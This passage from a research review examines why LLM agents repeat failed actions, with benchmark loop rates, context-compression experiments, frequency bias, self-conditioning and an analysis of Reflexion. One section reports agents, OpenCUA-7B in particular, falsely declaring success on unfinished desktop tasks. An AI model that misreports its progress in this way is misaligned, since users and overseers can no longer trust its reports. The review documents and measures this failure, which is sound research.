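| WorkArena | Basic tasks in office software | 64 | 34% | 58% |
| WebArena | Tasks on copies of everyday websites | 310 | 37% | 38% |
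| VisualWebArena | Web tasks that involve images | 276 | 46% | 29% |
| AssistantBench | Research on live websites | 108 | 46% | 7% |
| WorkArena++ | Longer tasks in office software | 348 | 78% | 15% |
| All | | 1,106 | 53% | 27% |

Repetition was by far most common in WorkArena++, where a task consists of several smaller ones and agents usually failed. Agents failed even more often in AssistantBench, but the experts noticed no repetition in at least half of those failed runs.

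The 53% is not comparable with a loop rate from string matching, because the experts didn't require identical actions and counted a single unproductive cycle even if the agent later recovered. It's unclear how consistently different experts would apply the label. Lù and colleagues report that two annotators agreed on 89.3% of a sample, but this figure measures agreement on whether the agent succeeded.

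Language models can apply the repetition label fairly well. When given the final accessibility tree, GPT-4o flagged 96.9% of the runs that the experts had marked as repetitive, and 80.4% of its flags were correct. A judge that flagged every run would be right 53% of the time. None of the language-model judges reached 70% precision when deciding whether a run had succeeded.

GPT-4o mini was much worse at spotting repetition. It found 46.4% of the marked runs with the accessibility tree, 18.5% with a screenshot of the last page, and 59.1% with neither. All versions of the judge could read the list of actions, where a loop is easiest to see, so the final page may have been a distraction.

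### What models do after three identical actions

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, tested whether a model can get out of a loop already under way. They ran agents with GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B on all the WebArena tasks and searched the logs for repeated actions. They checked by hand that the agent, not a broken website, was at fault. They then froze the runs at the third repetition and, for more extreme cases, at the sixth.

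Zhang and colleagues gave 13 models the same frozen runs, each containing the instruction, the agent's history and the current page, and asked for the next step.

In one of the runs, the agent is looking for an order dated 4/19/23. It has clicked element 1492 three times, although the page has no such element. Before the first click, the agent wrote that the order must be on page 2. It changed its answer to page 1 before the second click and back to page 2 before the third. OpenHands' stuck detector wouldn't count these clicks as repeats, because it requires the thoughts to match as well as the actions.

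Another model, o4-mini, scored each response from 0 to 2:

- 0 if the model repeated the action without noticing the repetition, as when it clicked 1492 again to reach page 1
- 1 if it did something else but didn't mention the repetition
- 2 if it acknowledged the repetition and did something else

Zhang and colleagues gave a silent change only one point because the model might have changed course by chance. They report the share of zero scores and an average score, and the last two columns below are calculated from those figures.

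| Model | Repeats the action | Changes it silently | Changes it and acknowledges the repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-reasoner* | 21.3% | 20% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.7% | 5% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 31.2% | 11% | 58% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32.5% | 10% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33.0% | 11% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.3% | 7% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 34.5% | 17% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.8% | 2% | 63% |
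| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.1% | 11% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-chat* | 41.7% | 23% | 35% |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.8% | 6% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 3% | 38% |

*Incomplete, because some of the frozen runs were too long for the model's context.

Most of the models repeated the failed action in about a third of cases or more, even with at least three failures in their context. Size made little difference within the Qwen family, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When a model switched to a different action, its output usually included a statement that it had been repeating itself.

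This suggests that noticing a loop is associated with leaving it, but the scoring can't establish that because it has no category for a model that acknowledges the repetition and then repeats the action anyway. The results therefore don't show how often models reflect on a loop without changing what they do. A model can also earn full marks for a new action that would fail for the same reason as the old one, since the test ends after one step.

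The percentages also don't measure how often each model gets stuck. Every model had to continue a loop that GPT-4o mini or Qwen2.5-72B had started, and a stronger model might rarely get into such a loop on its own. Small differences between models mean little, because o4-mini's scores matched those of human annotators on only 75.6% of a sample of 160 responses from the whole benchmark, although an exact repeat is probably one of the easier things to judge.

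### Loop ratios by model and environment

*TIDE* measures how much of a complete run an agent spends in loops. Its loop ratio counts a stretch of actions only if that stretch repeats the one immediately before it. The table gives the ratio for eight of the 17 models tested, with the share of tasks solved in brackets. WebShop is a simulated online store, and FrozenLake is a puzzle in which the agent crosses a grid without falling into holes.

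| Model | WebShop | ALFWorld | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 36.7% (15.0%) | 0.3% (52.1%) | 32.0% (59.0%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 5.7% (20.8%) | 0.5% (62.1%) | 37.7% (61.0%) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.5% (6.6%) | 10.4% (8.6%) | 63.3% (6.0%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.1% (20.8%) | 0.9% (16.4%) | 5.4% (12.0%) |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 35.7% (22.6%) | 1.4% (15.7%) | 1.4% (62.0%) |
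| gpt-oss-120b | 9.2% (26.2%) | 9.5% (50.7%) | 0.7% (99.0%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0% (41.0%) | 0.0% (80.7%) | 0.0% (97.0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% (43.2%) | 0.0% (80.7%) | 0.2% (100.0%) |

The same model can loop often in one environment and rarely in another. Phi-4-reasoning spent over a third of its WebShop actions in loops but only 1.4% of its FrozenLake actions. This may be because an agent in FrozenLake can see everything it needs to plan a route, whereas in WebShop it has to search and open pages to find out what is on sale. But Qwen3-30B-A3B looped far more in FrozenLake than in WebShop.

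*TIDE* concludes that larger models loop less than smaller ones of the same family. Qwen3's results in WebShop support this, as its loop ratio fell from 36.7% in the smaller model to 5.7% in the larger one. In FrozenLake, however, the larger Qwen3 model looped slightly more, and Llama's ratio rose from 5.4% at 8 billion parameters to 9.5% at 70 billion.

The ratios in ALFWorld are very low partly because the definition counts only back-to-back repetition. *Stop Going in Circles*, which uses a looser definition, found repeated steps in about a third of its ALFWorld tasks.

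#### Why a low ratio isn't enough

*TIDE* also compared loop ratios with a score that rewards agents for solving tasks in fewer steps. In FrozenLake, tasks with high loop ratios had low scores, but so did many tasks with hardly any loops. The paper therefore calls a low loop ratio necessary but not sufficient for good performance.

Avoiding loops isn't sufficient for success because an agent can fail in many other ways. It can buy the wrong product on the first attempt, or run several different searches based on a misreading of the request. Llama-3.1-8B looped in only 2.1% of its WebShop actions but still failed nearly four out of five tasks.

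"Necessary" makes sense for a single task, since actions used in a loop can't go toward progress. It's less convincing as a way to rank models. Phi-4-reasoning solved slightly more WebShop tasks than Llama-3.1-8B even though it looped 17 times as much. Loops do little harm to a model's average if they occur mostly in tasks it would fail anyway.

### Desktop and phone agents

*TIDE* applied the same measure to existing logs from tests of agents on phones (AndroidWorld), desktops (OSWorld) and Windows computers (WindowsAgentArena). The loop ratios were often much higher than those of the best models in WebShop.

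| Agent | AndroidWorld | OSWorld | WindowsAgentArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 44.8% | 21.3% | – |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 16.9% | 16.1% | – |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.6% | – | 19.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | – | 4.6% | 8.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 1.4% | 21.6% |
| GPT-4o with ScaleCUA-7B | – | 36.8% | – |

In the last row, GPT-4o planned the steps and ScaleCUA-7B, a smaller model, located the targets on the screen. This pair looped far more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on OSWorld but scored almost twice as well on *TIDE*'s efficiency measure, 15.8 against 8.4.

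Clicks made up about half or more of the looping actions for four of the five agents whose OSWorld logs *TIDE* examined more closely. *TIDE* takes this as a sign that the agents have trouble with *grounding*, or finding the right spot on the screen for an intended action. An agent that clicks just beside a button gets an unchanged screen and may try the same spot again. But agents click a lot anyway, so the share of clicks alone is weak evidence for this explanation.

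UI-TARS-1.5-7B had an efficiency score of 3.2 in OSWorld runs with loops and 28.0 in runs without them. Loops may not cause all of this gap, because failed runs tend to last longer, which gives the agent more chances to loop.

More recently, Lee and Choi measured how often small models that can run on a user's own computer exactly repeated their preceding action on OSWorld. Repeats made up 32.1% of steps for Qwen3-VL-8B, 29.8% for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and 7.1% for OpenCUA-7B. Some of these repeats will have been reasonable, such as scrolling down twice, but others were not, as when one agent kept pressing Ctrl+V to paste a web address although the clipboard was empty.

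OpenCUA-7B repeated itself least but also solved the fewest tasks, 27.2% compared with 32.8% and 35.3% for the two Qwen models. Its main problem was stopping too early. With a limit of 100 steps, it wrongly declared success on about 241 of 361 tasks in an average run.

When Lee and Choi doubled the step limit from 50 to 100, no model's success rate changed by more than about one percentage point. With longer limits and longer histories, fewer agents ran out of steps, but more claimed success without having finished. A falling loop rate can therefore hide a rise in false claims of success.

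None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro already had a loop ratio of zero in WebShop and ALFWorld, so newer models of that class probably loop very little in such text environments. Looping on desktop tasks is harder to predict, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio was 1.4% on one benchmark and 21.6% on another.

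## Why does an agent repeat an action when its failure is already on record?

Agents repeat failed actions partly because the scaffold has removed the record of the earlier attempt, and partly because the model makes poor use of a record still in its context. Experiments that delete or alter the record support both explanations. Language models also tend to copy patterns from their context, but the controlled evidence comes from simple choice and arithmetic tasks. Two other suggested causes have less support: observations that don't change, and reinforcement learning that narrows a model's behaviour.

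These explanations mostly concern repeats of the same action. An agent can also repeat a failed strategy because of a false premise, such as the Gemini agent's belief that it had no access to `/srv`. It can hold such a belief even if it remembers every command it has run.

### Lost records

Long runs produce more text than a scaffold can practically keep, so many scaffolds compress the context. In Chen and colleagues' standard setting, compression starts when the history exceeds 4,096 tokens (roughly 3,000 words). The scaffold keeps the instructions, the task and the six most recent messages. It tells the model to summarize everything in between and to preserve exact values and the actions it has carried out.

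Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of CodeGym runs when it had its full history and in 57.3% when it had summaries instead. The rate was higher when compression started earlier, rising from 51.0% with a threshold of 8,192 tokens to 64.7% with one of 2,048. When the scaffold cut off old messages at 4,096 tokens without summarising them, the rate was 65.3%.

Most of the other models also looped more with summaries, but one did not.

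| Model | Loop rate, full history | Loop rate, summarised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.0% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3% | 34.3% |

The Gemini models finished their tasks in fewer steps, so Chen and colleagues lowered the compression threshold for them to 1,400 tokens. Even then, many runs ended before compression started, which dilutes the effect in the table. On the 139 tasks where compression started for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the loop rate was 33.1% with the full history and 61.9% with summaries. The corresponding rates were 46.5% and 65.5% for Gemini 3.1 Flash, and 40.8% and 47.1% for Flash-Lite.

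This comparison may overstate the effect. A loop makes a run longer, and a longer run is more likely to trigger compression, so the selected tasks will include some where the summarised run happened to loop. The rates over all 300 tasks don't have this problem. Each Gemini figure comes from a single run per task, so the two-point difference for Flash-Lite could be chance.

#### Deleting one record

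To separate the effect of a missing record from compression's other effects, Chen and colleagues reconstructed 300 histories from Qwen3-8B's compressed runs, each ending just before the agent chose its next action. They made two versions of each history, one with the agent's most recent call and its result and one without, and sampled the next action eight times from each version.

The agent repeated the failed call in 3.3% of samples when the record of the failure was present and in 48.8% when it was missing. Half of the histories might have come from unusually loop-prone runs, but reweighting the sample to match the full set of runs still left a difference of 44.3 percentage points.

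This test directly shows that the agent uses the record to avoid an immediate repeat. The high repeat rate without the record isn't surprising, because deleting the latest step puts the agent back roughly where it was when it first chose that action, and it often makes the same choice again. Real compression is less drastic than deleting the latest step, because it keeps the latest messages and may mention older actions in the summary.

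The wording of the record seems to matter little. At 150 points where the agent had looped, Chen and colleagues replaced the original record with several alternatives:

| What the context contains | Samples that repeat the action |
|---|---|
| The original call and its result | 15.3% |
| One line stating the action and its result | 17.6% |
| The same line inside the summary | 16.5% |
| The result, without saying that the agent ran the action | 18.9% |
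| No record | 43.3% |

A summary that mentions the action should therefore prevent repeats almost as well as the original text. Ordinary summaries may cause some loops by leaving actions out, but this can't be the whole explanation, because summaries designed to list past actions barely lower the loop rate.

### Records that are present but unused

Qwen3-8B had a loop rate of 29.0% even with the full history in its context, so lost records can't explain those loops. Chen and colleagues found that the agent repeated a call still present verbatim in its context in a similar share of compressed runs (25.2%). In another 32.1%, it repeated only calls that the scaffold had already summarised. Compression therefore seems to add loops to those that occur anyway.

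A repeat rate of 3.3% can be consistent with a loop rate of 29.0% because small chances add up over a run. The full-history agent took about 12 steps per task. If it had an independent 3.3% chance of repeating itself at each step after the first, about 31% of its runs would contain a repeat. This is only an illustration, since real loops cluster and an agent can repeat any earlier call, not just the last one.

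Looping also became more common later in the episode. With the full history, looping actions made up 2.3% of the first five steps and 13.9% of steps 16 to 20. The agent may find old records harder to use as the history grows, or it may be that only difficult tasks last that long.

#### Loops and worthwhile retries

Some repeats are reasonable, so Chen and colleagues also tested whether the record helps Qwen3-8B tell them from useless ones. They took 150 points where the agent had looped and 80 *retry points*, where trying the same call again made sense because it had already returned different results earlier in the run.

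At each point they rebuilt the context in six ways and sampled eight next actions. The last two columns give the share of samples in which the agent issued the call in question.

| Condition | What the context contains | Looping points | Retry points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet executed | The history before the agent first ran the call | 73.7% | 68.4% |
| Proposed only | The same history, plus a note that the agent proposed the call but did not run it | 73.9% | 66.7% |
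| Proposed with observation | The same note, plus what the call would return | 29.0% | 20.6% |
| Just executed | The history up to the call's first run and its result | 4.9% | 5.6% |
| Record present | The full history up to the decision | 16.5% | 51.7% |
| Record deleted | The full history without the call's earlier run | 53.3% | 64.8% |

A note about the call, without its result, did not change how likely the agent was to issue the call. Adding the result to the note sharply reduced that likelihood, presumably because the agent had less reason to run a call whose answer it knew. At looping points, the record of actually running the call reduced it further.

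With the full history, the agent issued the call about three times as often at retry points, where repeating it was reasonable, as at looping points. The stated result alone made the agent less likely to issue the call at both kinds of point, with a slightly larger effect at retry points. A reminder containing only "this call returns X" could therefore discourage an agent from checking whether X has changed.

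At looping points, the repeat rate rose from 4.9% just after the call to 16.5% later in the run. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the record loses influence as the history grows. Selection could explain part of the rise, since they chose these later points because the agent had repeated itself there.

The experiment also covers only part of the problem, because many CodeGym calls succeed and return a fact, whereas a failed edit returns an error that the agent has to interpret. Qwen3-8B may be better at recognising that it already has an answer than at working out why an attempt failed.

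#### Correct reasoning, old action

A model can also work out the right action and then choose a different one. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (*LLMs are Greedy Agents*, 2025) studied this in a game where an agent repeatedly presses one of several coloured buttons. Each button gives a random reward around its own hidden average. To collect as much reward as possible, the agent has to try enough buttons to find a good one.

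In one experiment, Gemma2 27B, an open-weight model, had to write out UCB, a standard algorithm for this problem, and then act on it. UCB scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus for having been tried rarely, and the agent should press the button with the highest score.

The model identified the right button in 87% of its written calculations. When the calculation was correct, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried (the paper's introduction gives 64%). Schmied and colleagues call this the *knowing-doing gap*.

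This result shows that correct reasoning in the context may have little effect on the next action, which is a problem for any remedy that works by having the model write down what to do next. The model wasn't repeating a failure, though, since it preferred buttons that had given fairly high rewards.

### Copying from the context

Language models learn by predicting how a text continues. If a log contains the same command five times in a row, a sixth is a plausible continuation, whether or not the command works. The same tendency is useful when a user gives a model a few examples to follow.

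#### Frequency bias

*Frequency bias is* the tendency to choose the most frequent action in the context even when it yields low reward. Schmied and colleagues tested for this kind of copying with artificial histories of presses on ten buttons. They generated each history by pressing buttons at random, then repeated the last press up to 100 times.

Gemma2 2B chose the most frequent button 96% of the time and became more certain as the number of repetitions grew. Gemma2 27B chose it only 14% of the time and became less certain. The larger model had a different weakness, which the paper calls greediness: it settled early on the best button it had tried. After 50 presses, it had tried only 6.5 of the ten buttons on average.

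Because the researchers controlled the histories, the smaller model's bias must come from the repetitions, not the difficulty of the task. The button experiment also shows that repetition can itself make a model more certain, which casts doubt on the explanation of loops in *TIDE*. *TIDE* reports that agents' choices have unusually low entropy during loops, meaning that the model is nearly certain of its next action, and attributes the loops to overconfidence. But this result is a correlation, so the loops could be causing the certainty.

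Frequency bias is a less convincing explanation for the first repeat in a run. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a single record of a call made Qwen3-8B less likely to issue it again. The bias may matter more once an agent has repeated an action several times for some other reason, such as when a computer-use agent's short history contains four identical clicks. No one has tested this by varying the number of failed attempts in a realistic agent log.

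#### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a related effect in larger models. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. At each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning, and most of the models got the first turn right almost every time, but their accuracy fell over later turns.

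To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only whether the model updated the total correctly from the previous turn, so an old mistake didn't automatically make the new answer wrong.

Accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect the paper calls *self-conditioning*. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy also fell when the history contained errors.

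Qwen3 models with thinking turned on, which reason at length before each answer, were not affected even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue a pattern, or that removing earlier reasoning from the context may have helped them treat each turn separately.

Asking a model to check its previous total was less effective. It helped the Gemma3 models in early turns, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The thinking models hardly benefited and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

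The experiment measures mistakes in general, not repeated actions. The models also received no indication that their earlier answers were wrong. An agent that issues a bad command usually gets an error message, which might weaken the effect.

Sinha and colleagues looked for signs of self-conditioning in annotated failures from real agent benchmarks. They estimate that 48% of failures in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop and 20% in GAIA, a test of general assistants, resemble it. The evidence is weak, because they searched the annotations for descriptions that seemed to fit, such as overlong plans or misjudged progress, and these failures can have many causes.

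#### Thinking and loops

If loops came mainly from self-conditioning, turning on thinking should reduce them. *TIDE* ran two Qwen3 models with thinking off and on. These are their loop ratios (the share of actions spent in loops):

| Environment | Qwen3-4B, off | Qwen3-4B, on | Qwen3-30B-A3B, off | Qwen3-30B-A3B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 32.0% | 9.8% | 37.7% | 5.3% |
| WebShop | 36.7% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 0.7% |
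| Sudoku | 22.5% | 34.3% | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| BlocksWorld (rearranging stacks of blocks) | 15.8% | 28.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| ALFWorld | 0.3% | 4.4% | 0.5% | 1.3% |

Thinking greatly reduced looping in FrozenLake and WebShop, but in the other three environments the smaller model looped more with thinking on. Thinking may prevent loops that come from copying but not those where the model reaches the same wrong move by reasoning each time. The results are at least hard to explain by self-conditioning alone.

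#### Very long histories

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a possible case of copying in a much stronger model. An agent used Gemini 2.5 Pro to play the video game Pokémon Blue. When the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans.

The scaffold already had features that should have discouraged this. According to Google's description, reproduced in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), the scaffold summarised the agent's actions every 100 turns, and a second instance of Gemini criticised the agent's play every 25 turns. The agent also had instructions to explore.

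Google calls the observation anecdotal. It didn't report a repetition rate or replay the same situations with a shorter history, so the agent may have repeated itself because it had reached a harder part of the game.

#### Too much history or too little

Removing old turns from the context can stop an agent from copying its mistakes, but it can also remove the record the agent needs to avoid repeating them. Sinha and colleagues improved Gemma3 12B's accuracy by showing it only the most recent turns, which removed many of its old mistakes. However, their task requires only the latest total. Chen and colleagues' agents needed to know what they had already done, and they looped more when old steps were no longer in the context.

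*TIDE* found the same contrast when it withheld all history and showed agents only the task and the current observation. In FrozenLake, where the agent can see the whole grid, Phi-4-reasoning's efficiency score was 21.9 points higher without its history. In ALFWorld, where the agent must remember which cupboards it has searched, nearly every model's score fell to about zero. These scores measure progress, not loops, but they suggest that the best length of history depends on the task.

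### Observations that don't change

*Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) suggests that agents stay in loops when a failed action leaves the observation unchanged, as when an agent clicks a disabled button. The study used a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four movable parts called joints. Each joint has two positions, and whether it can move depends on the others. The agent doesn't know these dependencies and has 20 actions to free the target joint.

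In the first experiment, OpenAI's o1 controlled a robot arm and had ten attempts at the puzzle with each kind of input. It solved the puzzle in 80% of attempts with ordinary camera images, with images that included depth information, and with an exact description of each joint's position. But it took 11 steps to reach that success rate with ordinary images and 15 with the exact description.

Oddly, o1 was faster with ordinary images than with the exact description, even though it misread the result of its action 21.7% of the time with the images and only 4.9% of the time with the description. Zenkri and Brock wondered whether the errors were helping. The difference in speed could also be chance, since there were only ten attempts per condition.

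They tested the idea in a simulation that gave GPT-4o exact descriptions, except that, with a set probability, the program reported the opposite of what had happened. A stuck joint, for example, might be reported as having moved. The puzzle itself didn't change. They tried seven probabilities between 0% and 60%, with 30 attempts at each.

When no reports were false, GPT-4o solved the puzzle in 23.3% of attempts. Its success rate peaked at about 2.85 times that when 40% of the reports were false, then declined as the share of false reports rose further. With no false reports, about 80% of attempts contained a loop, defined as any sequence of at least three actions that occurs twice in one attempt. That share was about 26% lower when 40% of the reports were false, then rose again.

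Zenkri and Brock controlled the noise, so they have good evidence that it affected success. Their evidence that it did so by breaking loops is weaker because it rests on a correlation of −0.69 between loops and success. Some correlation would arise anyway because failed attempts last longer, which leaves more room for loops.

The explanation based on unchanged observations is even more speculative. A false report changes what the agent sees after a failed move, but it also gives the agent wrong beliefs about the puzzle, which might lead it to try joints it would otherwise have ignored. A better test would change something irrelevant in the observation, such as a clock on the screen, while truthfully reporting that the action failed.

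An unchanged observation still contains information. If a joint hasn't moved after the agent pulled it, something is blocking it, and the agent should try another. An agent that pulls the same joint again isn't using that information, so this explanation overlaps with the one that agents don't use the record of their failures.

Randomness doesn't reliably break loops either. When Chen and colleagues had Qwen3-8B sample its actions with some randomness instead of always taking the most probable one, its loop rate rose from 57.3% to 63.3%, although it also solved slightly more tasks. This was a single run on a different kind of task, so it doesn't contradict the lockbox result, but it makes it less likely that randomness helps in general.

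### Reinforcement learning that narrows behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes the behaviour that earned a reward more likely. If one way of reasoning earns rewards early, the model may use it increasingly often and stop producing alternatives. It would then have few other approaches to try when that one fails.

*RAGEN* (Zihan Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained agents with reinforcement learning on multi-turn tasks. Chen and colleagues cite it as showing that such training can trap agents in repetitive reasoning. This is evidence that training can produce repetition, but not necessarily of failed actions, because an agent could word its thoughts identically while making different tool calls.

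Schmied and colleagues found mostly the opposite in their button game. They trained Gemma2 2B with reinforcement learning on its own reasoning and the rewards it earned. After training, the model chose the most frequent button 35% of the time, down from 70%, in histories with up to ten repetitions. The rate remained high in histories with many more repetitions.

During training, the number of different buttons the model tried fell at first and then rose, ending 12 percentage points higher than at the start. Reinforcement learning can therefore narrow a model's behaviour at one stage and broaden it at another, so the result may depend on when training stops. The reward probably matters too. In the button game, a model that keeps pressing a poor button gets less reward, so training directly discourages that habit.

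Chen and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on CodeGym, with a reward for choosing the correct action. Qwen3-8B's loop rate fell only from 57.3% to 52.7%, perhaps because the model earned too few rewards to learn much. None of these experiments compares a leading commercial agent before and after its reinforcement learning, so it remains unknown whether that training contributes to the loops people see in everyday use.

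## How does Reflexion work, and what did it show?

In Reflexion, an agent that fails a task writes down what went wrong, then restarts the task with those notes in its context. In 2023, this helped an agent based on GPT-3 solve nearly all of a set of simulated household tasks, but it helped little with online shopping. Later tests with newer models gave mixed results. An agent without reflections often did nearly as well when given the same number of attempts.

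### The algorithm

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, divide the work among three components:

- The *actor* is a language model that attempts the task. In ALFWorld, the household simulation, it uses ReAct, a prompting method in which the model writes thoughts between its actions.
- The *evaluator* scores the attempt. It can be a language model, a fixed rule, a set of tests or a comparison with the correct answer.
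- The *self-reflection model* is a language model that reads a failed attempt and writes advice for the next one.

Trial t then goes as follows:

1. The actor works on the task and produces a trajectory τₜ.
2. The evaluator Mₑ computes a score rₜ = Mₑ(τₜ), which is often just "success" or "failure".
3. If the trial failed, the self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier reflections, and writes a new reflection srₜ.
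4. The scaffold adds srₜ to a memory that holds between one and three reflections, and drops the oldest if the memory is full.
5. The scaffold resets the environment and starts the next trial with the memory in the actor's context.

The model's weights stay the same throughout. Shinn and colleagues call the method verbal reinforcement learning because the reflection replaces a weight update. A score alone indicates only that the agent failed, whereas a reflection can identify the action to change.

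The ALFWorld environment signals only whether a task is complete, so the scaffold needs a rule for ending a failing trial. It stops the trial if the agent has repeated the same action and received the same response for more than three cycles, or if it has taken more than 30 actions. The first condition, a simple check for a stuck agent, would probably have missed the GPT-3.5 agent that kept looking for soap in cabinet 1, but the 30-action limit would have ended that run anyway.

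In Reflexion, the model writes its reflection after a trial has failed, so the reflection can't help the episode that got stuck. The next trial begins in a fresh copy of the household, which undoes whatever the agent did to its surroundings. The reset also clears the repeated commands from the context, where they might have encouraged the model to continue the pattern. Outside a simulation, a scaffold often can't reset the environment, for example after an agent has sent an email. Some developers therefore run the same procedure inside a single episode. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) did this in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* and found little or no gain.

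### The mug and the desk lamp

An example from the paper's appendix shows what a reflection can contribute. The agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. In the first trial, it decided to find a mug first and searched the drawers. It then reached desk 1, which held both a mug and a desk lamp, and picked up the mug.

It then thought that it needed to find a desk lamp and would start at desk 1. It was already there, so the command to go to desk 1 returned "Nothing happens". It moved on to desk 2, which had no lamp, but wrote that it had found one. It tried to use the lamp and got "Nothing happens", then repeated the command with the same result, and the trial failed.

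In its reflection, the model wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It noted that the lamp was on desk 1 and planned to go there first. In the second trial, the agent went straight to desk 1, picked up the mug and turned on the lamp.

Shinn and colleagues present this as the agent recognizing and correcting an inefficient plan. But the agent's diagnosis was wrong, because the order of the two objects didn't matter. The first trial failed because the agent tried to use the lamp at the wrong desk. In the second trial, it again took the mug before using the lamp, contrary to its own advice. The useful part of the reflection was the lamp's location, desk 1.

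The example also can't show that the agent needed a reflection. An agent without one could have solved the task in the same three actions if it had happened to start at desk 1 after the reset.

### The ALFWorld results

Shinn and colleagues ran the agent on 134 ALFWorld tasks, such as finding a spatula in a drawer or chilling a tomato in the fridge. With the simple stopping rule and reflections, it solved 130 of them over 12 consecutive trials. The plain ReAct agent stopped improving between trials 6 and 7. The paper reports a gain of 22 percentage points.

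The plain agent followed the same stopping rule and also got a reset and a new trial, but skipped the reflection, so extra attempts alone can't explain the gain.

A common error of the plain agent was to act as if it were holding an object it had never picked up. It then took a long series of useless actions without finding the mistake. Reflexion eliminated almost all of these cases, while 22% of the plain agent's runs still ended in what the paper calls hallucination. These runs probably include many that ended in repeated actions, since Shinn and colleagues describe their stopping rule as a way to detect hallucination and inefficient planning.

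Reflexion suggests that the memory helps in two ways. The agent can identify an early mistake and choose a different action or plan, which would be a change of strategy. It can also keep track, over several trials, of which cupboards and drawers it has already searched, which is closer to keeping a list. The experiment counts solved tasks, so it can't separate these two effects.

### Results that used an answer key

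Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion on 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles. After each trial, the scaffold checked the agent's answer against the answer key and gave the agent the result. The agent could retry a question until it had failed three times in a row. With GPT-4 as the actor and a Wikipedia search tool, Reflexion raised the share of correct answers from 39% to 51%. Agents without Reflexion never solved a question they had missed in the first trial, even though they sampled their answers with some randomness.

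A separate experiment tested whether reflection helps more than a record of the failure alone. The model was given the relevant Wikipedia passages and reasoned step by step, without using tools. One version received its last trajectory before it tried again. Another also wrote a reflection, and it scored 8 points higher. This is the paper's most direct evidence that putting a failure into words helps. But the gain amounts to about eight questions, and because the model took no actions, the experiment didn't test whether reflection stops an agent from repeating failed ones.

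A bigger problem is that the model learned from an answer key whether its answer was wrong, and an agent at work has no such key. In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty has been a member of more bands. The model answered Doherty and learned that this was wrong. In the next trial, it wrote that both men had been in seven bands, but concluded that Craig had been in more and got credit for a correct answer. With only two candidates, learning that one is wrong reveals the right answer. Few questions are that easy to guess, but learning that an answer is wrong always rules it out. This objection applies less to the 8-point result, since the version without a reflection presumably also saw that its answer had been wrong.

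In the paper's programming experiments, the benefit of reflection depended on the feedback. On 50 hard Rust programming problems, GPT-4 solved 60% in a single attempt. When it wrote its own unit tests and reflected on the failures, it solved 68%. With the tests but no reflections, it stayed at 60%. With reflections but no tests, it fell to 52%, because it couldn't tell when a program was already correct and made harmful edits. Each of these differences is only four problems. In *Re-ReST*, Dou, Yang and colleagues (2024) borrowed the ALFWorld stopping rule to produce training data, but they left reflection out of the finished agent because good feedback is often unavailable once an agent is in use.

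### Why WebShop was harder

Shinn and colleagues also gave the agent 100 shopping requests in WebShop. They ended the experiment after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improvement. Reflexion did not significantly outperform the plain agent, and the reflections it wrote after failed purchases were not helpful.

Shinn and colleagues explain this by the amount of exploration the task requires. In ALFWorld, the agent can see its options in the observations, so after ruling out one cupboard, it can pick another. In WebShop, it has to invent a search query, and because shop search engines often handle ambiguous wording badly, it may need a query quite unlike its earlier ones. HotPotQA also involves searching, but Wikipedia covers more varied material and the queries can be less precise. The researchers conclude that Reflexion can't solve tasks that demand a lot of diversity and exploration.

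This explanation is reasonable, but they didn't test it, for instance by measuring how much the queries changed between trials. Uninformative feedback could also explain the result. If an agent learns only that it bought the wrong product, it still doesn't know which of the customer's requirements it missed.

Other researchers have since found the same contrast between the two environments. *R³L* (2026) describes a training method in which the model reflects and retries. It reports that, with Qwen2.5-7B, the retry scored higher than the first attempt in 73.9% of cases in ALFWorld and 36.5% in WebShop.

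### Replications against a plain retry

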